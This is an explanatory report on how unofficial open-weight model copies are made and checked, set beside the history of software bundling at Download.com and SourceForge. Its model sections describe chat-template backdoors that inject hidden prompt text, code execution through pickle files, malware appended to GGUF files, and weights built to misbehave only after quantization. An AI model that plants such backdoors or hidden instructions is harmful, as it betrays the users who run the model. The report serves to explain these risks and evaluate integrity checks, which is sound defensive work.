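# Unofficial copies of open-weight AI models: what software download sites predict, and which integrity checks work

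## What an open-weight model download contains and who passes it on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone may download and run. Developers such as Google, Meta and Alibaba publish them on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest. The official release is the set of files that a developer publishes under its own account. But people who run a model on their own computer mostly download a smaller version that a volunteer made from the official files and uploaded under the volunteer's own name.

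Ordinary software has long been redistributed this way, sometimes with bad results. In the 2010s, free-download sites such as SourceForge and Download.com put their own installers in front of open-source programs. These installers were wrappers, programs that run before the original, and they offered people extra software they had not asked for. This is one form of repackaging, which means redistributing someone else's software or model with anything added, removed or changed. It is unclear whether unofficial copies of models will follow the same pattern. It is also unclear whether the usual checks would reveal it if they did, because even an honest volunteer produces a file that does not match the original.

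### The files in an official release

llama.cpp is a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. The manual for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool shows the official download of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. The weights fill four large files, and a small index records which file holds which part. Around them sit the configuration (how many layers the model has, how wide they are and so on), default settings for generating text, the tokenizer files, a readme, a licence and a usage policy.

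The tokenizer is the table and rules that split text into pieces, called tokens, and give each piece a number. The weights work correctly only with the matching tokenizer. Swapping two entries in the table makes the same weights produce different text.

Chat models also need a chat template, which turns the conversation into the exact text format the model requires. The template marks each speaker's turn because a language model reads a single sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. NobodyWho, a developer of software for local models, gives a simple example for Google's Gemma 4, in which markers open and close the user's message and then the model's reply. Real templates must also format tool descriptions, reasoning and images, and some run to hundreds of lines.

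The chat template is a program, and the attack in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) depends on this. Most templates use Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops, and the software that runs the model executes the template on every call. So a template can add hidden text ahead of anything the user typed.

Some repositories also contain Python code. A developer with a new model design may include the code that defines it, because the standard libraries do not support the design yet. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on a setting. The code can then do anything the user's account can do.

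### What three file formats can carry

For years the default format for weights was pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object, and those instructions can import a function and call it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the danger with a pickle file that contains a line of text and an inserted command to print a message. Loading the file printed the message and then returned the original text intact. If the command had printed nothing, the person loading the file would not have noticed it. PyTorch, the main library for building models, now loads only weights and a few related types from a pickle by default, but users can turn this restriction off.

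Hugging Face created the safetensors format to solve this problem. Loading a safetensors file cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the file has a text header of at most 100 MB that describes each tensor (an array of weights), followed by the raw numbers. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's hub.

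A security review by Trail of Bits (2023) found that the format's library did not, at the time, check the positions of the tensors against the total size of the data. A file could therefore contain stray bytes, or even be valid as another file type as well. The library's documentation on docs.rs now says the data must not contain holes, and the newer source code there includes an error for files whose last tensor does not end exactly where the file does.

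A safetensors label covers only the weight file, because the chat template, the configuration and any Python code are separate files. The weights can also cause harmful behavior without running any code, if someone has trained the model to do so.

GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and related programs use, puts everything in one file. The specification from ggml, the software library underneath llama.cpp, fixes the order:

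1. four identifying bytes, a version number, and counts of the tensors and metadata entries
2. the metadata
3. a table with each tensor's name, shape, number format and position
4. padding, then the weights

The file's metadata includes the tokenizer vocabulary and the chat template, along with optional fields for the licence, the person who quantized the model and the base model. Whoever writes the file fills these in, and nothing in the format ensures they are accurate, so a file can list Gemma as its base model but contain unrelated weights.

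Rewriting a model file's metadata takes no special skill. Debian's manual pages describe a routine maintenance tool that copies a GGUF file and gives the copy a new name, description or chat template. Checking the hub's web page may not reveal a changed template, because a repository often holds a dozen GGUF files. *Chat Template Editor*, a web tool for testing templates, comes with a warning that the hub's interface returns the template of one arbitrary GGUF file in the repository, so the file on the user's disk may have a different one.

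Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that programs loading the model read only the byte ranges listed in the table of tensor positions. An attacker can therefore append an entire program after the last tensor, and the model will run as before. A person or another program would still have to extract the hidden program and launch it. A safetensors loader would reject a file with data appended this way.

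Loading a GGUF file should not run any code except the template, which the C++ programs execute in a restricted engine. In at least one case, templates ran without a sandbox. Fogel and colleagues point to a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, that let a malicious template execute commands. Sandboxing prevents this, but it does not stop a template from adding words to the prompt.

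### Quantization, with four weights

Volunteers make their own versions mainly because official releases are too big. They shrink the models through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. According to the llama.cpp manual, Llama 3.1 8B takes 32.1 GB at 32 bits per weight, about half that at 16 bits, and 4.9 GB in a common 4-bit version. The largest Llama 3.1 model shrinks from 1,625 GB at 32 bits to 249 GB at 4 bits.

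For example, Q4_0, an old and simple method, splits the weights into blocks of 32. According to *Module quant_std* on docs.rs, each block stores one 16-bit scale and a 4-bit code (a whole number from 0 to 15) for each weight. The program that loads the file recovers a weight as scale × (code − 8). A block takes 18 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for 32 weights stored at 16 bits each.

In an example with four weights from such a block, −0.40 has the largest absolute value. Dividing it by −8, the bottom of the range, gives a scale of 0.05.

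| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Rounded | Stored code | Weight after loading |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| −0.40 | −8.0 | −8 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.27 | 5.4 | 5 | 13 | 0.25 |
| −0.03 | −0.6 | −1 | 7 | −0.05 |

Nobody can recover the original weights exactly from the stored codes, because the restored 0.25 could have come from 0.27 or 0.24. The stored bytes also depend on the scale, so using 0.049 instead of 0.05 gives the third weight code 14 rather than 13.

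Newer methods leave more room for such choices. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes how the "k-quant" family, which includes the common 4-bit type Q4_K_M, searches for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block. The person converting the model can supply an importance matrix, a set of statistics gathered by running the model over sample text, so that the search prioritizes accuracy in the weights that matter most. Two honest volunteers who use different sample texts will usually produce different files.

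### One model's route to a laptop

Fogel and colleagues note that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the ready-to-run GGUF files to the community, which had put more than 1.8 million of them on Hugging Face by April 2026. Google's Gemma 4 26B is a useful example because a Hugging Face forum user traced its path in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* while investigating its odd behavior. Bytes can change at five points along that path.

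1. **Google's upload.** Google publishes the weights, tokenizer and template. A developer can replace a file later, for instance to correct a template, so copies from different weeks may differ.
2. **Conversion to GGUF.** A volunteer, in this case one who goes by bartowski, downloads the release and runs a script that packs it into a single file. The numbers may stay the same, but their arrangement does not, and no official checksum applies any more.
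3. **Quantization.** The volunteer picks a method and perhaps an importance matrix. The llama.cpp tool also has options to overwrite metadata and to remove whole layers. The volunteer then uploads the result, which for the version in the forum post was a file of 9.7 GB.
4. **Delivery by the hub.** The user had fetched the model with Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with one command. For Ollama, Hugging Face serves the model as separate pieces: the weights file, a component for images, a file of settings and a chat template.
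5. **The program on the laptop.** Ollama assembles the prompt. For its own edition of Gemma 4 it uses purpose-built code instead of a template.

The error occurred in the fourth step, where the hub served Ollama a generic 159-byte template even though the volunteer's GGUF file still contained Google's long one. The user saw the same thing with several other volunteers' conversions, which suggests a fault in the hub's translation between template languages more than a mistake by any one person. No attacker was involved, and the model still loaded and answered, but with a different prompt format from the one it was trained on.

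A repository's owner can also make deliberate changes at this step. According to Hugging Face's instructions for Ollama, the owner can add one file with a replacement template, another with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and a third with settings. A person who inspected only the GGUF file would miss all three.

A template that doesn't match the original may still come from the original developer. A comparison of templates on PyPI, the Python package site, found four repositories that seemed fine in ordinary chat but gave the model a different prompt from the original's when the user supplied tools. One of them was a GGUF release by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, that didn't match Qwen's own source model.

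### Four kinds of copy

A user who follows such a route may end up with any of four things, including a mirror or an honest conversion. A mirror is an unofficial copy presented as byte-for-byte identical to the official file. An honest conversion is the official model in another format or at lower precision. Its bytes differ from the official file's, but nobody meant to change how the model behaves.

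An openly modified model has been changed on purpose, and its uploader says so. For example, Hugging Face's Ollama instructions mention an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights someone edited to remove the model's refusals. The uploader of a tampered or fake model conceals a change or passes off something else under a known name.

The last two differ in whether the uploader is honest, which no one can tell from the bytes. An uploader can also use one as cover for the other. In November 2026, Düzgün found two models on Hugging Face that their uploader advertised as uncensored, and both files had a Windows remote-access trojan at the end. People looking for an uncensored model expect it to differ from the official one, so a failed comparison would not alarm them.

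Copying and repackaging open-weight models is generally legal. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many Qwen models, lets anyone redistribute and modify the files, provided they pass on the licence and mark the files they changed. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also permits modified versions but has more conditions, including a "Built with Llama" notice. A hidden change, such as an added trojan, may well violate the notice terms.

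### Checksums, signatures and four questions

A checksum is a short value computed from all the bytes of a file. A SHA-256 checksum, the usual kind, has 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing any byte of the file changes the checksum. It helps detect tampering only if the user gets the expected value from a source the attacker does not control.

A digital signature is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity approved an exact sequence of bytes. A developer can cover a whole release with one signature by signing a manifest, which lists the files and their checksums.

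An integrity check may answer one of four questions:

1. Are the bytes unchanged?
2. Who published them?
3. Is this a faithful conversion of the official weights?
4. Is the model harmless?

These are different questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another. In the Gemma case, the hub gave a SHA-256 checksum for every piece, including the 159-byte template, so a download could match every checksum and still have the wrong template. Hugging Face also tells users that a signed upload guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe. Liu and Tsai observe that a dishonest volunteer can put a valid signature on a backdoored conversion.

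Verifying that a conversion is faithful requires repeating it from the official weights and comparing the results, which Liu and Tsai call re-derivation. This takes the exact recipe and sometimes the same kind of machine, since identical inputs can give different bytes on different computers. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the converted model is harmless. Researchers have built full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them, and a faithful conversion of those weights produces the bad behaviour.

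## What happened at SourceForge and Download.com

Download sites for ordinary software had an easier version of this problem, because each program had one official installer that anyone could compare a copy with. The best-known sites still wrapped programs in their own installers, in one case with the developer's agreement.

### Download.com and Nmap, 2011

Download.com had distributed free software since 1996 and belonged to CNET, a subsidiary of the broadcaster CBS. In July 2011 it began delivering some Windows programs through its own installer. Krebs on Security (2011) reprinted CNET's reasons. CNET said that as many as half of the people who started a download never finished installing the program, and that its installer would guide them through the process. It also said that the site relied mainly on advertising, and that the installer would show a single, carefully screened offer.

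One of the wrapped programs was Nmap, a free tool that security staff use to map the computers on a network. Its developer, Gordon Lyon, writes as Fyodor. He heard about the wrapper from Gerald Combs, the leader of Wireshark, another network tool CNET had wrapped. On 5 December, Fyodor (2011) warned Nmap's users in *CNet Download.com Bundles Software with Malware* that the download page gave the correct size for the official installer but delivered a different program, made by CNET.

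Fyodor's *Download.com Caught Adding Malware to Nmap & Other Software* describes how that program worked. It first contacted a server to determine what to offer. The opening screen had a big green button to continue. The next screen had the same button, but clicking it accepted a browser toolbar, a new home page and a new search engine. The decline button was off to the left. The earliest versions had no decline button, so users could refuse only by closing the installer.

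Because the server picked the offer, CNET could change it at any time. Within two days the offer went from the StartNow toolbar, which used Microsoft's Bing search, to the Babylon toolbar and then to CNET's own TechTracker. Microsoft told Fyodor that it had not known about the bundling and that its distribution partner had suspended business with CNET.

CNET had not changed Nmap itself. Krebs on Security scanned the wrapper without Nmap, and 10 of 39 antivirus products flagged the wrapper as adware or a Trojan horse. Download.com's general manager, Sean Murphy, called the malware warnings false alarms. By that Wednesday, McAfee was the only major antivirus company still reporting a problem, according to The Register's *sorry for bundling Nmap with crapware* (2011).

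CNET switched Nmap back to the official installer within a day of Fyodor's first message. It then apologized and said its policy was not to bundle open-source software, but it kept wrapping other programs, including games. *download.com “responds” to bad press about their malware* (2011) quotes a letter in which Murphy promised developers that they would be able to opt in to the installer and share its revenue. In early 2012 CNET deleted the promise of adware-free downloads from its policy page, and that June it removed Nmap from the site at Fyodor's request.

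### FileZilla joins SourceForge's program

SourceForge was the standard place to host open-source software in the 2000s. Dice Holdings bought it in September 2012, and in July 2013 SourceForge launched a pilot called DevShare. Developers who joined let SourceForge bundle other companies' offers with their Windows downloads and received part of the revenue. FOSS Force (2013) reported that SourceForge said the money would also keep its hosting free.

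FileZilla, a program for moving files to and from servers, was probably the biggest project to sign up. According to 404 Tech Support's *SourceForge’s DevShare adware program rears its ugly head with FileZilla* (2013), people who clicked the main download button got a 1 MB installer that offered the Ask Toolbar, HotSpot Shield and other extras. The installer also failed for some people on 64-bit Windows.

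The developer had approved this, and FileZilla's website disclosed under the button that the installer might include bundled offers. The site also linked to clean installers and their checksums. When users complained, the project's manager answered that the extras were optional and that people could untick them.

FileZilla was still bundling extra software in 2018, two years after DevShare closed. In *Removing Bundle Programs from Download*, a thread on FileZilla's forum, Mac users describe pressing the green button on FileZilla's own site and later finding the browsers Opera and Chromium on their machines. The project replied, "Nothing is installed without consent." One user answered that he had explicitly declined the offer and still got the extra software, and the thread doesn't establish who was right.

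### GIMP leaves, and SourceForge wraps its old downloads

Jernej Simončič began building the Windows installers for GIMP, a free image editor, in 2002 and later hosted them on SourceForge under the name GIMP-Win. Libre Arts' *Anatomy of SourceForge/GIMP controversy*, whose writer was affiliated with the GIMP team, describes how the team's relationship with SourceForge broke down. The team at first accepted a share of SourceForge's advertising revenue, but some of the advertisements imitated download buttons, and users who clicked them got adware instead of GIMP.

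On 5 November 2013 the GIMP team announced that it was moving the installers to its own server, and called SourceForge's bundling installer the tipping point. SourceForge replied nine days later that DevShare was entirely opt-in and that it would "NEVER bundle offers with any project without the developers consent." Simončič says that the team had specifically declined the offers. GIMP's *SourceForge, What the…?* (2015) explains that the team still left copies of its installers on SourceForge because so many links led there.

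On 26 May 2015, Ofnuts pointed out in *Sourceforge downloads* (2015), a message to GIMP's developer mailing list, that the GIMP-Win links now led to a 730 KB downloader instead of the real installer, which was about 91 MB. Simončič (2015) replied the same day that SourceForge had taken control of the project away from him, apparently because it was inactive. He had asked SourceForge to delete the project ten days earlier.

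GIMP's official statement says that SourceForge wrapped its installer around the project's files and put other software on users' systems. The statement does not name the other software or allege that SourceForge changed GIMP itself.

SourceForge had removed the wrapper by the evening of 27 May. Schumacher (2015), a member of the GIMP team, described it as "removed silently". On 1 June SourceForge announced in *Third party offers will be presented with Opt-In projects only* that it had stopped showing offers on unmaintained projects. Later that month it took down its existing mirrors.

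### "Abandoned" and "mirror"

SourceForge defended itself in *GIMP-Win project wasn't hijacked, just abandoned* (2015). It said the project's author had stopped using the site for downloads 18 months earlier, so its staff had kept the page current, labelled it as a mirror and listed SourceForge as its administrator. It also said that the offers were "easy-to-decline," that the original download was always available, and that the author had never asked to resume using the project.

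The GIMP team replied that users had ended up with software they did not want, and that it would never have given permission. The team has the better case on abandonment. Simončič had left the SourceForge page, but GIMP was in active development. *Updating gimp-win.sourceforge.net and Sourceforge old page as deprecated* (Simončič, 2013) notes that by December 2013 one of the old project pages already sent visitors to GIMP's own site. It may be true that he never asked to resume using the project, since he had asked for it to be deleted. SourceForge later told him that it had never received this request.

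The dates are also hard to reconcile. SourceForge described the offers as a two-day test that ended on 27 May. But Simončič had already objected to "offers" on his installer in his request of 16 May, where he said he would have shut the project down had he known. Either the wrapper had run for more than two days, or he was objecting to something he expected to happen.

How easy the offers were to decline depended on the user, and SourceForge published no figures. It said elsewhere that it kept security tools out of the program because security professionals rarely accept such offers, so the business relied on less wary users. This fits the GIMP team's complaint better than SourceForge's description, though it doesn't prove that those users felt tricked.

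SourceForge was repackaging GIMP rather than mirroring it, even though its wrapper went on to install the genuine program. The download link carried the name of GIMP's installer but delivered a different program less than a hundredth of its size. In *SourceForge and GIMP*, a post on the news site Slashdot (which Dice also owned), tresf objected that a modified file is no longer a verbatim copy. The GIMP team's terms for any future cooperation ruled out mirrors that wrapped its installers or served different ones.

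### Nmap on SourceForge, and GIMPshop

A week after the GIMP story broke, Fyodor (2015), in *Sourceforge Hijacks the Nmap Sourceforge Account*, accused SourceForge of doing the same to him. His old project page was blank, and the Nmap files were on a new page that only SourceForge's staff controlled. He added that the files seemed to be the official ones so far.

SourceForge responded with a long technical review, *Analysis of nmap project and data*. SourceForge said that Fyodor still controlled the original page and that archived copies showed it had been empty since at least 2001. It also said that its staff had created the second page in December 2011 and had only ever put unmodified Nmap releases on it.

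Fyodor (2015), in *Fyodor responds to Sourceforge analysis*, said the page was empty because Nmap had distributed its files through SourceForge's web hosting instead. So the charge that SourceForge had seized his account looks weak. His other complaints were stronger. The largest green button on the mirror page was an advertisement for FileOpenerPro, which he described as spyware, and the page used Nmap's name and logo without permission. He thought Nmap "just got lucky" that the public outcry came before SourceForge had wrapped it too. SourceForge took the page down that month, and Fyodor, in *SourceForge nmap project analysis*, hoped it would do the same for any other project that asked.

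So the Nmap copy was a true mirror, and the danger was in the page around it. 404 Tech Support similarly reported that SourceForge had taken over the account of the video player VLC but had not modified the project's files.

GIMPshop began as a fork, a separate version built from GIMP's published code, with menus that Photoshop users would recognize. GIMP's *The Price of Being Popular* warns that somebody other than the original author now uses GIMPshop to load third-party software onto people's computers. This case involved neither a download site's owner nor a consenting developer. The warning does not include the operator's identity, the names of the added programs, or how anyone found out, and it gives no sign that the operation had stopped.

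### What the new owners changed

DHI Group, Dice's successor company, sold SourceForge to BIZX on 28 January 2016. In *SourceForge Acquisition and Future Plans*, the new president, Abbott, wrote that closing DevShare had been the "first order of business" and promised never to bring it back. FOSS Force's *SourceForge Loses DevShare* places his announcement on a Tuesday evening, and Internet News' *SourceForge Attempts to Rebuild its Integrity* (2016) covered it on Wednesday 10 February. Abbott said the program had ended the week before, so it closed in the first days of February.

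Abbott also planned to extend HTTPS to all of SourceForge. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a site. Without it, someone on the same network could alter both a download and the checksum shown beside it.

SourceForge has since gone back to mirroring. It introduced a directory of projects hosted elsewhere so that people searching the site could still find them, and its staff keep the copies up to date. In 2015 the GIMP team warned that any promise from SourceForge might become worthless at the next change of management. The new management ended the bundling, but the new promise also depends on whoever owns the site.

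### Would a checksum or a signature have exposed it?

For most of these downloads the answer is yes, as long as someone checked the first file before running it. The table shows what a user would have found by comparing that file with whatever the original developer had published.

| File the user received | Developer's checksum | Developer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Download.com's installer for Nmap | Does not match | Does not verify |
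| FileZilla's bundled installer | Covers only the clean installer | Could be valid, because the developer agreed |
| SourceForge's installer for GIMP | Does not match | Missing, because SourceForge made the file |
| Nmap from SourceForge's mirror | Matches | Verifies |
| GIMPshop from the later operator | GIMP's own never matches a fork | Useful only if the fork's first author signed releases |

One person, Adrian Likins, did run the check on GIMP. In a comment under SourceForge's defence of the takeover, he reported that the site still listed the size and SHA-1 checksum (an older type than SHA-256) of the 91.1 MB installer, but the file he received was 730 KB and had a different checksum. SourceForge could have replaced the listed values at any time, so a careful user would have needed the checksum from GIMP's own site, where they could have downloaded the program instead.

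Both wrappers ended by running the real installer. A user who clicked through the offers and then checked the installer the wrapper had fetched would have found that it matched the official copy, even though the toolbar was already in the browser.

FileZilla is the hardest case for both checksums and signatures. The contents of its bundled installers varied, so the project could not publish a checksum for them. A reply from its forum, quoted in a discussion that stevekemp started under the title *Filezilla installer is suspicious again*, gives this as the reason a user's comparison had failed. The difference the user found was real, but the developer had approved it. A signature would not have helped either, because the developer could have signed the bundle too.

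The original developers had the most to gain from checking. A script that downloaded Nmap from the big download sites every day and compared it with the official release would have detected the wrapper on the first day, with no effort from users. The script would have had to download the file as an anonymous user, because Krebs on Security found that Download.com gave registered users a direct link. Krebs also found that developers who paid for a premium listing could apparently avoid the wrapper.

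People noticed by other means. Ofnuts saw that the GIMP download had become tiny. Combs tipped off Fyodor, more than four months after CNET began using its installer. A Krebs on Security reader wrote that his employer had blocked Download.com since late that summer because the employer's security software flagged the installer as a Trojan.

### What the cases leave open

These reports establish that respected hosts wrapped other people's programs for money and could do so without changing a byte of the originals. They give little indication of how often it happened. Fyodor wrote of "thousands" of wrapped packages at Download.com, while CNET had said its initial rollout covered a limited number of Windows programs. SourceForge admitted to wrapping a "very small number" of unmaintained projects.

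Even for GIMP, the number of people affected is uncertain. The Slashdot post by tresf put SourceForge's GIMP downloads for Windows at more than 1,000 a day. If all of them came through the wrapper, a two-day test would have affected roughly 2,000 downloads. If the wrapper was already running when Simončič complained on 16 May, the figure would be over 11,000.

The known cases are also skewed toward famous programs whose developers had large audiences. When Combs sent a cease-and-desist letter, CNET removed the wrapper from Wireshark only. CNET stopped wrapping Nmap overnight after Fyodor protested, but Fyodor (2011), in *Updates on Download.Com caught adding malware to Nmap installer*, found that a children's coloring program on the site still came with the wrapper. The developer of a little-known program might never have learned that a site was wrapping it, and few people would have heard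 them if they had complained.

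## How often download sites delivered unwanted software

Several groups have tried to measure how common bundling was by downloading programs in bulk and checking all of them. Their estimates range from 1.3% to 62%, mostly because they chose different programs and defined "unwanted" differently.

Much of the unwanted software found on download sites was potentially unwanted programs (PUPs), which are adware and similar software that is intrusive but not outright malware. Typical examples are a toolbar that changes the browser's search engine and a "PC cleaner" that reports imaginary faults and charges to fix them.

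### Flagged files on 20 portals

The largest study is *Costly freeware* (2018), by Rivera, Kotzias and colleagues. Between June and November 2016, they crawled 20 download portals, sites that list free programs from many developers. An automated browser looked for every free Windows program on each portal and clicked through to the download. It obtained 190,869 of the 325,660 programs on offer, or about 157,000 different files, since some programs shared the same file.

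The researchers checked the files with VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with about 70 antivirus engines. Because engines make mistakes, they reported two rates: 8% of the files were undesirable if more than three engines had to flag a file, and 26% if one was enough. The higher rate probably includes many false alarms. A similar study, *Automated analysis of freeware installers promoted by download portals* (Geniola, Antikainen and Aura, 2018), reports that one engine flagged an empty zip archive.

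About three quarters of the files that failed the stricter rule were PUPs, and the rest were malware.

Two of the 20 portals, Eazel and DescargarMP3, served only flagged files, which raised the average rate from about 4% to 8%. They supplied under 4% of the collection but 48% of the files that failed the stricter rule. On the other 18 portals, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 8.5%, and Download.com's was 3.5%.

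Eazel and DescargarMP3 belonged to the same company, Vittalia Internet. Whichever program a visitor chose, the portal delivered an installer generated for that visitor. The installer offered the chosen program, then a series of others, such as a trial antivirus or a PC cleaner. It also installed itself without asking. None of these files had been submitted to VirusTotal before, because each one was new. When the researchers submitted them, more than three antivirus engines flagged each file. In a standard test environment, the installers showed no offers. The researchers found 12 more Vittalia portals on the same servers.

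On Soft112, one of the ordinary portals, the same file appeared as 47 different programs, including "debt collection service london". Uploaders with a bad record on one portal usually turned up on others too. Some portals only linked to files instead of hosting them, so a developer could pass the portal's check with a clean file and swap it later. Rivera and colleagues saw little sign that such swaps were common.

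Files listed under a famous company's name were no safer than others. Of the files listed with Adobe as the author, 17% were undesirable. The company that signed DescargarMP3's installers also signed most of the undesirable files listed under Adobe and Microsoft, so those files were probably wrappers around real programs.

Rivera and colleagues define freeware as proprietary software, distinct from open source, and give no separate rate for open-source programs. Their figures therefore apply to programs like GIMP or Nmap only by analogy.

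### What the installers did when someone ran them

Scanning an installer can miss software that it fetches later, so Geniola and colleagues ran the installers. In 2016 they took up to 200 promoted programs from each of eight portals, plus 20 popular ones from the developers' own sites. To imitate a user in a hurry, their system read the buttons from screenshots and clicked whichever looked most like "Next" or "I accept". It completed 792 of 1,177 installations.

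Only 1.3% of the 792 installers contained files that six or more antivirus engines flagged. Almost all of these were potentially unwanted programs. The one serious threat was an Android rootkit, which can't infect Windows.

Geniola and colleagues also report that nearly 10% of the installers came with a third-party browser or a browser extension. Their detailed counts are lower, with 38 installers (about 5%) adding extensions to Internet Explorer and seven bundling Google Chrome. The higher figure may count each extension separately, since those 38 installers made 69 additions in total.

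They concluded that the portals were not distributing malware and that the bundled PUPs came mostly from the programs' original developers. Their evidence was that installers from developers' own sites also added extensions, but only 15 of those installers ran successfully, so the comparison is weak evidence. The portals also differed a lot. The installers from MajorGeeks added no extensions, while 64 installers from FileHippo added 16.

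The researchers also tested whether installers check the files they download. Many installers are small programs that download the rest of the software when they run. In 100 cases where an installer fetched a program file over an unencrypted connection, the researchers replaced that file with their own. The installer ran the replacement immediately in 55 cases, left it on the disk in 37 and deleted it in eight. Checking the installer's signature beforehand would not have protected the user, because the installer was genuine.

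### Why one count reached 62%

In February 2015 the antivirus company Emsisoft examined the 50 most-downloaded programs on Download.com and found that 31 came with potentially unwanted programs (PUPs). Aheliotech's *62% of the Top 50 Download.com applications bundle toolbars and other PUPs* reprints the full list. Emsisoft then tried the top ten programs on each of ten other portals, and its *Potentially Unwanted Programs slow down your system and can be harmful* reports that nearly every portal had at least one with a PUP. Emsisoft sells software that removes PUPs, so it had an incentive to define them broadly.

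All three groups covered Download.com, which makes it possible to compare their methods on a single site.

| Study | Date | Programs from Download.com | What counted as unwanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Emsisoft | February 2015 | The 50 most downloaded | Any extra program or settings change that Emsisoft considered a PUP | 62% |
| Rivera and colleagues, looser rule | June 2016 | 5,161 files, everything the crawler could get | At least one engine flagged the file | 25.5% |
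| Rivera and colleagues, stricter rule | June 2016 | The same 5,161 files | More than three engines flagged the file | 3.5% |
| Geniola and colleagues | 2016 | 146 promoted programs | Six or more engines flagged a file that the installer contained or fetched | About 2% |

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. Emsisoft counted Dropbox when it came with Avast's antivirus and Chrome when it came with the cleaning tool CCleaner. A stricter reading of its list would drop Avast and CCleaner, seven programs that promoted only their own maker's software or toolbar, and one that Emsisoft listed because it considered the program itself a PUP. That would still leave 21 of 50, or 42%.

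Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of programs. A developer with millions of users has many installations to sell, while the developer of an obscure program has almost none. Rivera and colleagues argue that their figures are more accurate because they include obscure programs. Including them does give a more accurate rate for a portal's catalogue, but not for a visitor's risk, because visitors mostly download popular programs. A portal could have a 3.5% rate across its catalogue and still give a PUP to half its users. None of the three studies weighted its results by downloads.

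The dates may matter too, because browsers were warning people about bundled downloads during the sixteen months between Emsisoft's count and Rivera and colleagues' visit to Download.com. But nobody repeated Emsisoft's count with the same method, so we cannot tell how much the situation had improved.

VLC, Firefox and 7-Zip, all open-source programs on Emsisoft's list, came without PUPs. Three programs are too few to give a rate, but they fit the idea that bundling was mainly a way for makers of proprietary freeware to earn money.

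### How pay-per-install worked

Much of this bundling was paid for through pay-per-install, a business in which distributors earn a fee for each extra program their installer puts on a machine. Two research groups described it in 2016. Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, collected the offers of four large networks every hour for a year. Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero (2016), in *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, used records from 3.9 million computers whose owners shared data with the antivirus company Symantec. A typical sale went like this:

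1. An advertiser, such as the maker of a toolbar, gives its program to a pay-per-install network and agrees to a price per installation.
2. Someone with a program that people want, or a website that attracts them, joins the network as an affiliate. The network wraps the affiliate's program in its own downloader.
3. The affiliate puts the bundle on its own site or uploads it to a download portal.
4. When a user runs the bundle, the downloader sends the network details of the computer, such as its Windows version and browsers. The network replies with 5 to 50 possible offers.
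5. The downloader skips programs the user already has, along with offers whose advertiser wants to avoid an antivirus product on that computer. It shows the user between one and ten of the rest, sometimes with one button that accepts them all.
6. The downloader reports which programs the user installed and which affiliate delivered them. The advertiser pays the network, and the affiliate gets a share.

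According to Kotzias and colleagues, some networks let affiliates earn money from other people's free programs, including GNU software. An affiliate could therefore profit from an open-source program without asking its makers. Download.com ran its own pay-per-install service and invited developers to join when they uploaded a program.

Thomas and colleagues found that the price of an installation depended on where the user lived. It was about $1.50 in the United States, about $0.80 in Britain, and between $0.02 and $0.10 in much of the world. One of the largest companies in the business reported revenue of $460 million for 2014.

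Criminals had separate networks that installed malware silently, and these paid only $0.01 to $0.18. Kotzias and colleagues found little overlap between the two markets. Of 90 million downloads with a known source, they found only 5,586 in which a PUP had downloaded malware from any of 70 common families. They suggest the commercial networks avoided malware to protect their reputation with security companies.

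The networks still worked hard to avoid detection. A fifth of the offers that Thomas and colleagues collected came with instructions to avoid computers running particular antivirus products. When Google began scanning downloaded programs for unwanted software, the networks put them in zip files. After Google extended its scans, the networks switched to rarer archive formats and later to password-protected archives, and told users how to open them.

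Some offers also checked for VirtualBox, a program that simulates a computer and is popular with security researchers. Geniola and colleagues ran their tests in VirtualBox, so their 1.3% may be too low.

### How many people it reached

Thomas and colleagues estimate that pay-per-install networks accounted for more than 60 million download attempts a week. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and the estimate comes from Safe Browsing, the Google service that warns Chrome and Firefox users about dangerous sites and files. In an average week between June 2015 and January 2016, Safe Browsing showed 35 million warnings about downloads linked to pay-per-install and 28 million full-page warnings about sites that often distributed such downloads. For malware, the two kinds of warning totaled about 22 million a week.

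These are warnings, and many people who saw one presumably stopped. Some who saw a full-page warning may never have tried to download anything. Counting only files that the researchers had tied to one of the four networks gives 3.5 million downloads a week. They consider this a minimum, because Google did not have a copy of every such file. Download portals were only one of many sources that sent people to these downloads, and others included video sites, game sites and sites for pirated software.

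In the Symantec data, 54% of computers had at least one program between January 2013 and July 2014 from a publisher that Kotzias and colleagues classed as a publisher of potentially unwanted programs (PUPs). This class was broad. A publisher could qualify if antivirus engines flagged little more than 5% of its files, and the class included BitTorrent, which makes popular file-sharing software. The researchers traced about a quarter of PUP downloads with an identifiable source to 24 pay-per-install services.

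### Fake and altered downloads in 2026

All of those figures are at least ten years old. The evidence from 2026 covers individual campaigns and gives no rates, but it shows that people now bundle free software with programs that steal passwords or let someone else control the computer, rather than with toolbars.

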